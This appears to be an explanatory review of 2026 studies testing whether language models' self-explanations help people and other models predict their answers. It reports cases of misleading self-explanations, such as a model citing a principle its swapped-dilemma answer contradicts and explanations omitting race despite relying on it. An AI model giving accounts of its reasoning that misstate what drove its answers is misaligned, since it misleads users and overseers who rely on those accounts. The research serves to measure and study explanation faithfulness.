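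The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records of people such as patients, employees and bank customers, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. For example, a model might have to predict from an employee's pay, age and job whether that person will leave the company soon. The altered version of the question uses another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. The predictors were five language models.

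Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. This is much better evidence than a precision score without a baseline.

The size of the gain depends on the predictor, and the weakest of the five gained more than the strongest even as a share of the possible gain. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, which is 34% of the possible gain. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, which is 23% of the possible gain.

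Some of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' bias towards expecting edits to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same after an edit, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation might do this just by making the original answer sound well supported, even if it did not identify the features that affected the model's answer.

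### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, to test whether any sensible explanation would have worked just as well.

| Models explained | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
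| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have access to some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. But the borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model whose answers they were predicting.

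One example shows what a model's own explanation can add. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had joined the company recently, while Sonnet's emphasised that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. When her record was altered to give her more time at the company and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they used that model's explanation, and were wrong when they used the other model's.

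### A principle that did not hold

In one of the dilemmas, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. Four men will die if the car continues straight, and four women will die if it swerves. GPT-5.2's answer was to continue. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". A reader who relied on this principle would expect the same answer if the men and women were swapped. In that version its answer was to swerve, so the men would die in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

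The stated principle does not fit both answers, but two answers are too few to establish that the model's real rule is to spare women. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question from each model. A model that chose at random would switch between continuing and swerving in half of such pairs, so researchers would need to ask both versions many times to find out what GPT-5.2 usually does.

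Random variation in a model's answers limits the score that explanations can achieve in any test of this kind. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B the same questions repeatedly and calculated that even a predictor who knew its most common answer to every question could reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

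Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors gave the wrong answer after seeing it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The term is slightly too strong, because the definition also includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

The explanations helped least with the dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. With the Gemma models, explanations of answers to dilemmas made the predictions worse.

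In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. This is little evidence that explanations generally mislead because the models conceal considerations their developers discourage them from using, such as gender and race. The models may instead be bad at describing how they use features that are relevant to the task. Individual explanations can still leave out sensitive features. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention race or marital status, although its prediction changed when those features did.

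### People gained less than language models

The predictors in these experiments were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) also tested 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. As with the illusion of explanatory depth, people felt they understood more than their predictions showed.

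The results varied with the way Hong and Roth had altered the original question. Each row covers 100 predictions.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantity word, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption changed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
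| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |

When the follow-up question was nearly the same as the original, people could do well by predicting the same answer, so an explanation could add little. Prediction was much harder when the follow-up changed an assumption. A typical example is whether the president would have visited Berlin if France had had a president instead of a king. An explanation of the original answer may not mention the condition that has changed.

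The volunteers' written reasons show how they used the explanations. One volunteer was predicting GPT-4's answer to a question about whether few American pupils are guaranteed a school lunch. The explanation mentioned a national programme of free and cheaper lunches for eligible pupils, and the volunteer applied the eligibility criterion to the new question. Another explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this case as an example of a plausible detail that led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

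Two language models that took the same kind of test gained far more from explanations than the volunteers did. The weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model had less to gain because it was already better without explanations. On questions with added background facts, for instance, it scored 62.7% without them, compared with 40.5% for the weaker model.

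These gains are not directly comparable with the volunteers' two points, because the language models saw explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The language models could also answer that there was too little information to make a prediction, so some of their improvement may have come from attempting more questions. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to assume that an explanation that helps a language model will help a person.

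The kind of question that showed the largest gain also depended on the predictor. Replacing a key term often produced the largest gains for the weaker model, while changing a quantity word produced some of the largest for the stronger one. Someone comparing two sets of explanations could therefore reach a different conclusion with other questions or another predictor.

On the questions the volunteers had answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found closer agreement between GPT-4 and people, but they asked both to judge what an explanation logically implies, which leaves less room for personal judgement than guessing what a model will answer.

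### Reasoning, evidence and fluent summaries

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage, across 1,204 question pairs.

The attributions came from a method that alters parts of the passage and ranks them by their effect on the model's answer. The researchers inserted the highest-ranked sentence or words into a fixed template, or gave the ranked evidence to another language model to rewrite fluently. The table shows the gain in the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

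| Explanation | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting of the attribution | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The words that the attribution method ranked highly were useless without their context. Fluent rewriting also removed most of the benefit of quoting the important sentence, so an explanation can become easier to read but less useful for prediction.

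The chains of thought did best, but much of their advantage came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model produced the reasoning.

Some of the reasoning may even have contained the answer to the follow-up question. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. It could do this without learning any general rule about the model. Separating explained inputs from test inputs, as Hase and Bansal did, is not enough to prevent this if both questions concern the same facts.

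Other tests showed no such advantage for reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations were about equally useful. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more useful than the reasoning, which was more than five times as long on average.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models' self-explanations are often inaccurate, developers could try training models to produce better ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). To collect training examples, they had an AI agent look for surprising responses, mostly in real conversations with users. The agent then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the surprising behaviour still occurred.

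In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the mistake. The agent concluded that Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. This explanation can predict mistakes about other code, and the experiments had already partly tested how widely it applies.

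Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their behaviour in this way. They gave the trained models' explanations of new cases to other language models, called simulators, which had to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in them were often wrong.

The same explanations can help a weaker simulator and hurt a stronger one. Suppose the claims in the explanations are right 65% of the time. A simulator that always follows them will also be right 65% of the time, which raises its score if it would otherwise have scored 55% but lowers it if it would have scored 75%. The stronger simulator would benefit only if it could tell which claims to ignore. The same could be true of a person who has experience with a model.

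A narrower kind of training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues described a possible edit and trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the edit would change their behaviour. The models became better at answering this for new conversations. They also improved on questions that contained a planted hint about the answer, although the training had not targeted such questions. However, a person can ask about an edit only if they already have a feature in mind, as with TCAV.

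Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on examples of both models' behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' result, but the outside models in that work had not been trained on examples of the behaviour they were explaining. An outside model trained on thousands of examples may learn most of what a model's own explanation would add. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that privileged access might appear only with more training data.

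None of the three tested tools that read a model's internal activations helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits better than it could from the conversation alone. One tool describes activations in sentences, so in principle it could have stated a rule. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. An explanation in words that leaves out how the output depends on the feature is no better for prediction than a heat map.

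### Choosing the altered inputs

All these measurements depend on which altered inputs the researchers chose. If they derive the new questions from the explanation, as Chen and colleagues did, they may miss features that the explanation leaves out. For example, if the watermark classifier could explain itself and mentioned only the breast, the questions would probably not test the watermark, and the explanation could get a perfect precision score.

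Changing features regardless of the explanation avoids this problem but can produce impossible cases. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a medical record edited to describe a woman in her thirties who had gone through the menopause at 40 or later. They used real records instead, but features that always occur together in the data then also occur together in the test. If every executive in a dataset had a high salary, the test could not show whether a model relied on the job or the salary.

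Mayne and colleagues changed at most two features in each record. With ten yes-or-no features, only 55 of the 1,023 other possible records are that close to the original. When they allowed up to five changes in an experiment with Qwen3-32B, the NSG fell as the altered record got further from the original, so the explanations helped most with cases very similar to the one explained. The main results therefore provide little evidence about whether a predictor understood how the model treats a whole class of cases.

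Predicting a model's answers to inputs less similar to the one it explained may also require knowledge that the explanation does not contain. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person also needs to know what weight it would give for the bill.

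Chen and colleagues told their annotators to use their own knowledge when an explanation left something out. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators should expect it to answer yes when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. But if the model has learned that pigs eat only plants, it could answer no without contradicting its explanation, and the test would count the explanation as imprecise.

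An explanation can also seem more informative about a model than it is, because people can learn facts about the world from it. Someone who learns from GPT-4's explanation that pork is uncommon in Morocco may answer questions about Moroccan food better, and so predict GPT-4 better whenever it answers correctly. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation does not remove this effect, because only people who see the explanation learn the fact. A borrowed explanation is a better comparison, since another model could have supplied the same fact.

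A test of class-level understanding would need more than one explanation and a nearby case. Researchers could show people explanations of a model's answers for several records in a dataset, then ask them to predict its answers for others drawn at random from the same dataset. None of these five studies did this.
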